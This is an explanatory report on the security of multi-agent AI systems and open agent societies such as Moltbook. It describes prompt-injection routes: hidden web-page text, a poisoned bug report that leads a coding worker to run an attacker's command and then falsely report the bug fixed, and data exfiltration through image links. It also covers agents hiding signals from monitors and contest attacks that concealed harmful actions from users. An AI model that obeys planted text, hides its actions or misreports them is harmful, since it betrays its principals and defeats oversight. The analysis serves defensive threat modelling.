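# Security of task-specific multi-agent AI systems and of open societies of AI agents

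## Agents, task systems and open societies

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again until it finishes the task or someone stops it. People connect agents in two different ways. In a task system, a company or programmer chooses a handful of agents for a defined job and fixes their roles and links. In an open society, many long-lived agents run by different parties interact in an environment that strangers can join, such as a platform where the agents belong to thousands of unrelated people.

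Both task systems and open societies face attackers who try to turn agents against the people they work for, and both can go wrong without an attacker. But in a task system, one party decides who takes part, owns every agent and sets the purpose, and much ordinary security practice relies on that party. Open societies have no such party, which raises the question of which security properties change without one. Researchers can build a task system and attack it in a laboratory, but much of what they know about open societies comes from simulations or from one website.

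### What an agent consists of

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes the software around the model. A program called the harness runs the model in a loop, turning its output into actions and the outcomes back into text for it to read. The harness may pause for human approval before certain steps. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools: web access, files, code and outside services.

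Suppose someone asks an agent why the total in a spreadsheet looks wrong. The model writes a request to open the file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then identifies a column of numbers stored as text and proposes a correction. The harness makes the correction and returns the new total to the model for checking. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They also caution that by words like "plan" they mean only output that we would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

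A model retains nothing about a task between runs. All its information about the task is in its context, the text that the harness supplies at each step. Developers therefore add persistent memory, which is text saved in one session for use in later ones. This makes an agent far more useful, but it also means that harmful text, once saved, can reappear in later sessions.

Every agent has an operator and a principal, each a person or an organisation. The operator deploys the agent and can change or stop it. The principal is whoever gives the agent its authority to act. Someone who runs an assistant on their own laptop is both, but in a bank's customer service the operator and principal may be different.

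Agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what the others know or do, through messages or something they share. Reid and colleagues count a shared folder as a link, just like a direct message, and two copies of one design as two agents, since each has its own context. A hundred agents in a company that never message each other or touch the same document do not form a multi-agent system.

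### A coordinator and its coding workers

The most common task system in 2026 writes software. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to add a password-reset page to a web shop. A coordinator agent reads the existing code, splits the job, and starts one worker to change the database, another to write the page and a third to write tests. Each worker starts with little in its context beyond the coordinator's instructions, works through its own loop, and returns a short report. The coordinator reads the reports, resolves conflicts and answers the programmer.

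A handoff occurs when one agent passes work or information to another. The pattern of links between agents is the system's topology. Here it is a star, because everything is meant to go through the coordinator, but the workers also edit the same folder of code, so one can influence another through a file without the coordinator's involvement. In a mesh, every agent can reach every other. In a chain, work moves along a line, and a task system whose agents work in a fixed order, each receiving the previous agent's output, is a pipeline. Companies that let agents deal with customers tend to prefer an even simpler arrangement. Reid and colleagues describe a router agent that passes a query to a specialist with the whole original context, often with only one agent active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstanding between agents.

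A task system has closed membership, but its input is very often open to outsiders. The operator of the coding system knows how many agents are running, wrote or chose their instructions, and can shut them all down, but does not control what they read. Workers read text written by strangers when they look up how to use a software library or work through users' bug reports.

### Moltbook and the agents that use it

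The best-studied open society began as a hobby project in November 2025, when the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger spent a weekend building a relay between WhatsApp and a language model. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces how the relay grew into a general assistant that changed its name from ClawdBot to Moltbot and then, on 30 January 2026, to OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free software that runs on the user's own machine and connects a language model of the user's choice to fifteen or more messaging services. It keeps its memory in local files, including SOUL.md, which sets the agent's personality. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that other people write and share through a public registry. The registry held more than 5,700 skills by February.

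On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum on which agents post, comment and vote and humans may only read. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it in March. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) describes how an agent joins. A person tells their agent to read an instruction file on how to register and take part. The agent receives an access key and a link. The person uses the link to claim the account, confirming an email address and posting a code on X. The agent then sends its posts to the site as software commands, and it may have to solve a puzzle meant to show that it is a machine. At launch the site scheduled agents to return about every four hours. Its documentation now recommends that they return every thirty minutes to check notifications, answer comments and read the feed. An account can therefore stay active for months without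 a human command for each post, although its operator may still have chosen the topics and tone.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within 72 hours. The security firm Wiz then found about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, quotes a Wiz researcher who said he could have registered a million agents within minutes. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many independent participants. Many of the extra agents on Moltbook may have been created in play, but the site had no check that could distinguish play from an attack, or an agent from a simple script.

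Growth has since almost stopped. In March, Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* cited the site's own figures of 2.8 million agents, of which just under 200,000 had a verified human owner. On 1 October, Exame gave the figures as 2.92 million and 214,000. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents, a count close to the number with verified owners.

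The platform also looks less like a society because a few accounts came to write most of the posts. In Exame's sample from June to September, ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the posts, compared with 6 per cent for the top ten in the first, viral phase. Three of the accounts Exame examined posted about every three minutes, well above the published limit of one post per half hour. Exame sampled at four fixed times a day, so the exact share could be off, but sampling alone can hardly explain so large a gap. Studies from February and September therefore cover rather different populations under the same name, and the number of accounts in either period does not show how many independent parties took part.

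### Closed simulations

Much of the research on agent societies uses a third kind of system, the closed simulation, in which one operator runs the whole society for research or play. For example, a researcher might fill an imaginary village with thirty agents, give each a biography and a memory, and let them talk for a simulated month. The agents persist, gossip and have no common job, as on Moltbook, but one person controls the system, as with the coding team, and can pause everything, edit a memory and run the month again.

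Simulations are good for experiments because the researcher can change one link or plant one hostile agent and compare the outcomes, which nobody can do on a live platform. But the researcher also picks the attacker, and usually builds the whole population from one or a few models. A simulation can show that a message is able to spread through a group of agents, but it can only suggest how often messages spread among agents with different owners, models and tools.

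### How text becomes an instruction

The most important attack on all of these systems is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text that it reads as data. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a café's website, where a sentence in pale grey type asks any AI assistant to end its summary by complimenting the pumpkin soup. The agent then does so. The café's owner only had to write a sentence on the café's own page, without breaking into any system. If the sentence also told the agent to repeat the whole instruction in any message it sends to other agents, and the agent did so, the injection would be self-replicating.

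This works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. The operator's rules, the user's request and the café's page are all in that sequence, separated by markers. Developers train models to give some marked parts more weight than others. This helps, but it creates a tendency that unusual wording can overcome, not a rule that the machine enforces. Engineers largely solved a similar problem in databases by letting programs send a command separately from data such as a customer's name, so that a command contained in the name never runs. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, but the software around an agent can limit what the agent does after reading a page.

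Better engineering of the input would not remove a further difficulty, which is that agents are often supposed to follow instructions they find. A coding agent that reads in a project's documentation which command starts the tests ought to run that command. An OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by fetching a file from a website and following the instructions in it. This differs from an injection because the owner asked for it, but the agent can't establish that from the file alone.

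Nolan reports the three conditions that, according to security researcher Simon Willison, make an attack on an agent serious. Willison calls them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow an instruction written by a stranger and send that stranger its owner's correspondence, which the agent has permission to read but the stranger does not. The agent is then a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a component with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

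Security engineers decide which of these possibilities deserve attention by writing a threat model, which states what is protected, from whom, and through which entry points an attack could come. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give one for a single OpenClaw agent in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*. Its entry points are incoming chat messages, web pages and documents, skills from the public registry, devices that pose as the owner's, and other users where several people share an installation. Most of these sit at a trust boundary, a point where information or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The obvious boundary in the coding team surrounds the whole group, and an operator may see no need for others inside it. On Moltbook, there is a boundary between every agent and every other owner's agent.

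Experiments mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the goal, since getting an agent to mention soup is easier than getting it to send a file. It also describes single attempts. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries (1 − 0.95²⁰). On a forum, where a thousand agents may read the same post, one post gives an attacker many tries. These tries are far from independent if the agents are built on the same model, because such agents tend to fail together.

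### How common each kind is in 2026

Most agents in use in 2026 probably don't belong to a multi-agent system that anyone designed. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding was the main exception. They also noticed unplanned connections, where different employees' assistants interacted through a shared document, calendar or code base. Such a group fits the definition of a multi-agent system but is hardly a task system, because no one assembled it or gave it a task.

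Surveys of executives give higher numbers. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders in the United States between April and June, and 15 per cent claimed to have scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). The others were still testing a few agents or extending their use. The research firm IDC found that 29 per cent of agents interact with each other, according to Leah, which sells agents to enterprises. A later Tata Consultancy Services survey of over 1,300 executives, covered in the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, gave a figure of 9 per cent for agents that safely coordinate work across company applications.

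I would not average these surveys' results, because they asked different questions, and an executive who reports "orchestrated" agents may mean agents that share a dashboard but never communicate. They all show that using connected agents is a minority practice, so the newer figures qualify the Australian finding without overturning it. Coding is also the leading use in the surveys. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 31 per cent of technology professionals said that their organisations used agents at scale for software development, the highest share for any use, according to NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain*.

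Operators also limit how much their agents do on their own. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) and found that 68 per cent of production agents take at most ten steps before a human has to intervene, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026).

Open societies are even rarer. Moltbook is still the only large public example with a research literature, but that may change quickly. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers in the United States and Canada. Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people have activated one, that a quarter of them use it daily, and that Meta wants to link Muses into a large network where they work together for people and businesses.

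Such a network would fit neither description neatly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each agent runs in its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and that each user decides how much access it gets. Millions of principals with no common purpose would give the orders. Yet if the network admitted only Muses, Meta alone could presumably still change or stop every member. Nobody has that power over the OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, which run on their owners' machines.

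## What a classification of multi-agent systems does to the threat analysis

An analyst who thinks of Meta's planned network of Muse agents as a society will probably start with strangers and fake accounts. An analyst who thinks of it as a company's product will start with Meta's servers and staff. Neither analyst is wrong, but their threat models will differ because they chose different labels before looking at any attack.

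Researchers classify multi-agent systems by at least four criteria: what the system is for, who can join it, who governs it and whose goals the agents pursue. From a system's label, an analyst can quickly infer who might attack, where an attack could enter, why the agents trust each other, what would count as harm and who could do something about it. But people also assume things they haven't checked.

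### Sorting by purpose

*Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into problem solving and world simulation. In problem solving, agents with different expertise work together on a job such as writing software or controlling robots. In world simulation, agents play the people in a game, a market or a town, and a researcher studies what happens. The paper surveys what people had built, not what could go wrong with it, and the split works well for that purpose. For example, simulations often let agents talk directly to each other, and many give them no feedback on their performance, because the researcher wants to analyse the outcome rather than improve the agents.

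A multi-agent system's purpose does not determine who might attack it, why its agents trust each other, what harm could result, or who can intervene. An analyst who starts from purpose may well assume that a problem-solving system has an outside attacker, who gets in through the user's request or the documents the agents read. The analyst may also assume that the agents trust each other because one team wrote them all, that the harm is a wrong action or a leak, and that the operator can fix it. For a simulation, the same analyst may see hardly any attacker, since the researcher supplied the text, and may assume that the worst outcome is a misleading result and that whoever is running the simulation can stop it. These assumptions are accurate for many research systems, but they have to be checked for each one.

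*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, a 2023 survey by Xi and colleagues, gives a fuller account of simulated societies, which it describes as open, persistent, situated and organised. Agents can come and go without breaking such a society, it outlasts what any one of them does, it exists in a particular environment, and it has rules and roles. Persistence matters for security because it gives planted text time to do damage. A society can be open in this sense even if a single researcher adds and removes all the agents and no stranger can get in. Moltbook is open in a way that matters far more to an attacker, because its operator doesn't choose the members.

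*The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a virtual town as an example, which makes it a good test of the classification. The paper sorts threats by origin. Some come with the language model, such as invented facts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). Others arise because an agent has tools, memory and a knowledge base that someone can tamper with. One agent in the town plays Eva, a shop assistant who remembers customers' habits, sends them promotional emails and reorders stock through a link to the inventory system. If the shop is simulated, an attacker who hijacks Eva can place simulated orders. If someone connects the shop to a real supplier, the attacker can run up a real bill, even though Eva's biography and the map of the town are the same.

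### Sorting by openness

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes closed multi-agent systems from interoperable ones. A closed system has a single control plane, the layer of software through which one party configures and directs all the agents. An interoperable system brings together agents from different developers. It therefore needs common protocols, a way to register and find agents, checks on unfamiliar agents and tools, and some governance of the whole system, all of which a closed system can do without. The paper also separates federated interoperability, between businesses that already trust each other, from open interoperability among strangers.

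Whether a system is closed or open changes where an analyst looks for the adversary. In a closed system the attacker is normally outside, and the danger inside is misplaced trust between agents. Wibowo and Polyzos describe a "poisoned pipeline", in which the fixed order of work stops a compromised agent from reaching tools it was not given, but also passes its output to the next agent, which accepts it as trusted. In an open system the attacker can be a member. An agent might falsely advertise itself as a financial adviser, for example, so even its description of itself becomes an entry point. The harm can reach other owners' agents, and whoever runs the registries and sets the standards is responsible for much of the remedy.

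A system's openness is a better guide than its purpose to who the attackers are, because openness describes who can join. But closed membership doesn't keep out text written by strangers, and closed systems differ a good deal from one another. Some use a fixed workflow, in which each agent can use only the tools at its own step. Others let agents converse freely as peers, so a compromised agent can try to persuade any of the others, and Wibowo and Polyzos call the potential damage in that case unbounded.

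### Sorting by who governs

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, set either by agreement among themselves or by a platform. An open environment has no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

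Of the four classifications, this one is the most useful for identifying who can apply security controls. In the singular tier, the deploying organisation can apply every control itself. In the federated tier, it controls its own agents, and the shared framework governs what passes between organisations. In the open tier, much depends on public infrastructure that is immature or does not yet exist. The basis for trusting an agent also changes across the tiers. An organisation knows where its own agents came from, and it can rely partly on the framework for assurance about a partner's agents. With a stranger's agent, it has to verify what it can and assume the worst about the rest.

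Each tier keeps the risks of the one before and adds others. An organisation on its own faces misunderstandings at handoffs and errors that pass from agent to agent. Federation adds partners whose interests diverge and commitments that one side can't undo. For example, once an agent has sent customer data to another company, the sender can't recall it. Open environments add Sybil attacks and the possibility that agents capture the registries and reputation systems meant to check them. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such capture has not yet happened at scale, so this part of their analysis rests more on theory than on incidents.

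A system's purpose does not tell an analyst which tier it belongs to, because systems with the same purpose can fall into any of the three. A company's own coding assistant is under singular governance. An open-source project whose contributors each use their own coding agents is federated, because they all work under the project's rules. A coding agent that calls unvetted outside services during a long task is working in an open environment. Insurance claims processing also appears in all three tiers. It can be an internal pipeline, a service that settles simple claims under set procedures, such as Allianz's Nemo, or a system that accepts documents an unknown agent may have written.

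The tiers have weaknesses too. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to deploy there, but they warn that a company may place a customer service system in the singular tier by mistake, because a customer or supplier may be using an agent at the other end. Someone else governs that agent, or no one does, and the company didn't choose to deal with it. The boundaries also depend on what counts as an organisation, which for Reid and colleagues can be a whole business or a single team. They assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and treat dealings between consumers' agents, which presumably make up much of Moltbook, only as background.

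### Sorting by whose goals the agents pursue

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) contrasts distributed, cooperative systems, such as a team of agents designed for a task, with decentralised ones, in which agents with possibly competing goals share an environment. In a cooperative team, an analyst looks for a member that has been attacked or is faulty. Where goals compete, an agent can be the adversary while working exactly as its owner intended. For example, a buyer's agent may hide from the seller how much its principal would pay, without having malfunctioned or been hacked. What counts as harm in such a system depends on whose side the analyst is on, and whoever writes the rules of the market may be best placed to act.

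Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that security is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. This applies to both settings, so testing each agent separately is not enough. Monitoring messages may not be enough either, since agents could in principle hide signals in ordinary-looking text. They deliberately describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible before those threats have been widely observed, so their list is little evidence of how often each one occurs.

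Agents with conflicting motives can still be under central control. In the party game Werewolf, which Guo and colleagues use as an example of simulation, some players have to deceive the others to win, so the agents compete even though one researcher controls them all. Advertisers that bid against each other on one exchange also compete under a single platform's rules. Reid and colleagues allow for this by subdividing their federated tier according to whether participants' interests are cooperative or divergent. An analyst who equated "many motives" with "no central control" would miss a platform's power to exclude a cheat.

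### Does purpose predict the risk?

A multi-agent system's risk tends to vary with its purpose. A team built for a job often has fixed members, one principal, real tools and a short life. A simulated society often has many members, long memories and no tools, and reads only text that a researcher wrote or generated. Purpose is therefore a reasonable basis for a first guess about risk, as a stand-in for five other properties: who may join, how many principals there are, what the tools can do, how long text persists, and how much of that text comes from untrusted people.

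Security reviewers have started to describe these properties directly. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works, list eight dimensions that shape how far an attack reaches and how much damage it does. They are:

- the topology;
- the protocol, including whether a message keeps its origin and purpose as it travels;
- which agents take part, and how independent they are;
- how agents reach joint decisions;
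- where the system stores information, and for how long;
- membership and trust;
- which agents hold authority;
- who can observe what happens.

Purpose is not on the list, but the list reflects reviewers' judgement rather than a statistical finding. Testing whether purpose predicts incidents would require good incident data, which Reid and colleagues note are scarce.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish four starting positions for an adversary. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system. A user-level adversary comes in through the normal interface, a member adversary controls one or more participating agents, and an infrastructure adversary controls a shared component, such as the coordinator or the memory store. Three awkward cases show that knowing a system's purpose helps little in predicting which of these adversaries to expect.

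Experiments in a simulated town and in applications have shown that a self-replicating injection can spread between agents. One could also spread through a simulated village with no tools and no web access, but someone would first have to insert the text. An external adversary has no way to do this, because the village reads nothing from outside. The remaining danger is mostly a spoiled experiment. That could still matter if the simulation informs policy, a use Guo and colleagues list for these systems, because a government that relied on a tampered simulation might make a bad decision. If the researcher lets the villagers search the web for recipes, the system's purpose stays the same, but anyone who publishes recipes online becomes a possible attacker.

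The coding team from earlier is a harder case because all four classifications put it in the more reassuring group. It solves problems, has closed membership, belongs to one organisation and pursues one goal. But its workers read strangers' text and can run commands, and an external adversary can exploit that combination without joining the team. An analyst would learn more about such a system from a list of what each worker can read and do than from any of the four labels.

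A customer service system can change even when the company does nothing to it. Suppose a furniture shop has tested its support agent against impatient humans, and one day a customer sends an agent to argue about a broken chair. The shop always had to expect hostile users, so the adversary's position may not have changed. But the customer's agent can keep arguing all night, it may remember what worked last time, and a third party may have hijacked it while it was visiting other websites. The shop's agent can also be a threat to the customer's. The shop may never find out that it is dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues point out that it can't enforce disclosure, since an agent can use the page intended for people. They would call the arrangement federated if the shop had identified the customer and could rely on them to keep to its terms, and open otherwise.

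A system's purpose still helps in deciding what counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues treat a change in agents' behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a property that someone has stated in advance. The operator of a refund system can easily state that it must pay valid refunds and no others. Such a property is much harder to state for an agent on Moltbook. If the agent changes its opinions after reading a thousand posts, someone may have manipulated it, or it may have done what its owner sent it there to do. An open society without a common job still has things worth protecting, such as each owner's passwords and files, but its members may agree on little else that needs protection.

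### An insurer's claims system in three settings

A hypothetical insurer uses a system of three agents to settle valid claims. An intake agent reads claim forms and their attachments, an assessor compares each claim with the policy, and a payment agent sends the money. At first, only people file claims. Later, claimants send agents to file and negotiate for them. Finally, the insurer gives its intake agent an account on a public forum, where it answers questions and invites people to make claims. Each column of the table adds to the one on its left.

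| | People file claims | Claimants' agents file and negotiate | The intake agent also works on a public forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance tier** | Singular | Federated if the insurer can identify the agents and rely on their owners to keep to its terms; otherwise open | Open |
| **Agents involved** | The insurer's three | Claimants' agents as well | Also an unknown number of strangers' agents, several of which may belong to one person |
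| **Possible adversaries** | A dishonest claimant; the author of an attached document; someone with access to the insurer's systems | A claimant's agent that follows dishonest orders, or that a third party has hijacked | Anyone who can open an account, or a hundred accounts |
| **Entry points** | Forms, invoices, photographs and repair reports | Live messages, including an agent's statement about whom it represents | Posts, replies, votes and links |
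| **Basis of trust between agents** | The insurer chose and configured all three | Identity checks and terms of use, where they exist | Nothing reliable by default |
| **Typical harm** | The insurer pays a false claim or reveals a customer's records | The agent agrees to a settlement or sends data that the insurer cannot take back alone | Coordinated false reports; planted text that the agent stores and uses in later claims; public disclosure of private details |
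| **Who can act** | The insurer | The insurer for its own agents; whoever sets the shared terms for dealings between agents | The insurer for its own agents; the forum's owner for accounts; each stranger for their own agent |

The purpose is the same in every column, but almost everything else that a threat model needs is different. The table has no row for authority, so its columns should not be read from left to right as a scale of danger. Suppose the forum agent were a separate one that could only write replies and post a link to the claim form. An attacker who took it over would get an embarrassing reply out of it, and perhaps a link to a fake form. In the left-hand column, a sentence hidden in a plumber's invoice might pass from the intake agent to the assessor and then to the payment agent. The insurer could therefore lose more money through its private pipeline than through its public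 account. An analyst who relies on openness and governance can be misled in the same way as one who relies on purpose, without also checking what each agent is able to do.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (October 2026) separates three relations that a single diagram of links tends to merge: which agents can send messages to which, who can authorise a protected action, and who can carry it out. In its reimbursement example, an agent may relay someone's approval of a payment without being entitled to approve the payment or trigger the payment tool.

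In the insurer's case, the payment agent receives a message that the assessor has approved claim 4471. The message may be false or out of date, and the agent cannot see the claim's true state. It can request the payment, ask for verification or do nothing. If it requests the payment, a separate program at the payment tool checks the proof of approval. An attacker who controls only messages can therefore mislead the payment agent about almost anything but still lacks that proof. Joining a public forum would add thousands of possible senders to the map of messages, but it would not necessarily add anyone to the list of those who can approve or pay.

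The protection depends on the paper's threat model, in which the adversary can influence messages and compromise particular credential holders but cannot alter the official record or the program that checks proofs. The model doesn't cover an infrastructure adversary who can rewrite the insurer's claims database. It also doesn't cover the more ordinary problem of a human approver who signs off a well-forged invoice in good faith.

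### How well existing frameworks cover the threats

Most organisations start a threat model from a published framework, which lists threats and recommended practices, so anything the framework omits tends to be missing from their analysis. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores sixteen frameworks against a catalogue of 193 threats. It was a response to a request for information from NIST, the United States standards institute.

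Nguyen and colleagues began by compiling an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component and to explain why each threat differed from those already known for single models. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them and revised or removed the weak ones. The final catalogue has nine categories, including injection, memory poisoning, identity and provenance, and the coupling of agents to tools. Each framework received a score on a three-point scale for every threat, and Nguyen and colleagues set an average of 2 as the minimum to expect.

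Most frameworks covered the threats poorly. Non-determinism, the tendency of a system to behave differently from one run to the next, was the worst-covered category, with an average of 1.231 across the sixteen frameworks. It makes a passed test less reassuring. Data leakage was next at 1.340, and five threats were not covered by any framework. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guides, scored best overall. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office scored best on the development and operation of systems, as opposed to their design.

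OWASP's score of 65.3 per cent can't be the share of threats its framework covers, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, so none can cover a majority overall. The figures are consistent if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by three. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just under the expected minimum, and a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33 per cent. OWASP, the highest scorer, would be about 48 per cent of the way from the bottom of that scale to full coverage.

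The ranking is useful for choosing where to start, but the catalogue of 193 threats behind it is tentative. A model proposed the candidates, one expert reviewed them in what the paper calls the initial round, and the literature survey meant to check each threat was still under way at publication. Some entries also have little to do with multi-agent systems. In one, malicious code captures a keystroke so that a person approves an action by accident, which could also happen to someone using a single agent.

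Yang and colleagues propose a stricter test for whether a threat is multi-agent, which is to remove the interaction between agents and check whether the failure changes. If it doesn't, the system inherited the failure. Otherwise, interaction may have made the failure worse or created it by combining harmless parts. The test doesn't apply to a few threats, such as collusion, that can't exist without interaction. A model's explanation of why a threat is new is much weaker evidence than this comparison.

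In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) examined a different OWASP document, a guide specifically about multi-agent systems. They proposed seventeen additional classes of threat and judged that the guide partly covered seven of them and missed the other ten. One of the missing ten is unsafe delegation, in which an agent that should only check work inherits permission to carry it out. In another, an attacker splits a harmful task among agents so that each receives a piece that is acceptable on its own. The seventeen also include damage caused by defences. For example, a filter that rewrites messages to remove hidden signals can also remove a detail that the next agent needs.

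These are two researchers' judgements about gaps, and the proposal contains no measurements of how often any of the seventeen occurs. Most of its examples involve a small team with assigned roles, in which a planner makes the plan, an executor carries it out and a verifier checks the result. A few go beyond this, such as the use of AI-generated messages to manipulate the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The insurer would find plenty in the proposal about its three internal agents, but much less about the public forum, where it cannot control who joins.

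## How hostile instructions reach an agent

For an injected instruction to work, the attacker has to put it where an agent will read it, the model has to follow it, and the agent needs permission to carry it out. Getting the instruction read is often the hard part in a task-specific system, but in an open society the attacker can do it by creating an account and posting.

### Entry into a task system

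Suppose a stranger files a bug report about the web shop from earlier, with one paragraph addressed to AI assistants. The coordinator assigns the bug to a worker. The worker's model outputs a request to open the report, and the harness adds the full text to the context, below the coordinator's instructions. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it next outputs a request to run a command the stranger chose. The harness handles this request like any other, so unless a rule or a person stops it, the harness runs the command with the worker's permissions. The worker then reports that it has fixed the bug.

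In a task-specific system, typically only a few agents read documents, web pages or the results of outside tools, and the rest see only what those agents pass on. The operator can list these few agents and limit what each may do. This protects the other agents only partly, because an agent that reads injected text can include it in its report. But the attacker still has to reach one particular agent, usually without knowing its instructions or tools.

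The security firm Gray Swan runs a public competition, with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, that measures how often models follow hostile instructions in text they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round with 464 participants and 41 scenarios. Each scenario specifies an ordinary user request, a harmful action, and a spot that an attacker could plausibly control, such as a code comment, a product review or an advertisement beside a booking form. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. For example, one email assistant had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

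Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information. But other features of the study's design lower the rates. The attempts include unsubmitted drafts; among submitted attacks alone, 12.8 per cent succeeded. Participants also varied widely in skill, and an attack that did its damage but left a clue in the agent's answer usually counted as a failure. A practised attacker with good information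 might do considerably better than the averages.

The thirteen models also date from 2025, so the rates don't describe the models that most operators use now. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model from the company Reflection. Gray Swan has also started a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, which should give a more realistic picture because a finished product has safeguards around its model.

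### Injections on public web pages

Competitions measure what motivated people can do. Two teams have instead searched Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages, for injections that people had already planted.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Two reviewers then removed the tutorials and news articles that merely quote such phrases. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

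Very few of these were after anyone's data. Almost 8,900 tried to spoil an AI system's output, for instance by demanding random numbers. About 4,100 told it to leave personal or copyrighted material alone, and 3,100 tried to make bots give themselves away. Some 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job applicant. Only 13 asked for secrets or hidden instructions, though another 157 tried to make the system run a damaging command. (One injection could have several purposes.)

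In four out of five Common Crawl cases, the site's own operator had planted the injection. Users had added only 220, in comments and similar places, as the stranger did with the bug report. About 87 per cent of the full set were invisible to a human visitor because they were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, or in tiny or pale type.

Khodayari and colleagues also asked thirteen models to summarise pages that contained 100 of these injections. Small models obeyed in 4.2 per cent of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6 per cent. The small models obeyed most often, in 8 per cent of runs, when software had first reduced the page to plain text. Many developers do this to save space, but it removes the markup that would show a model that the injection was hidden. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools in this test, and most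 of the injections asked for something silly, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would hand over a file.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent behind each match, and had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, including a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at theft looked like experiments by website owners. Other pages contained instructions for the visiting agent to delete the files on its user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the rise may amount to a handful of pages.

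Neither search covers much of social media or anything behind a login, and both would miss a site that shows its injection only to AI visitors. Searching for familiar phrases also finds crude attacks more readily than careful ones, because a careful attacker would avoid those phrases. The low sophistication that Google reports is therefore partly a result of its search method. The evidence still suggests that a coding agent reading ordinary web pages will rarely meet a serious attack by chance, but an attacker targeting a particular company can send hostile instructions to its support address.

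### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The damage a successful injection can do depends on the agent's access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) first set out the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, and stressed how easily the third condition is met. An agent that cannot send email may still load an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the image's address, or show its user a link that sends the data when clicked.

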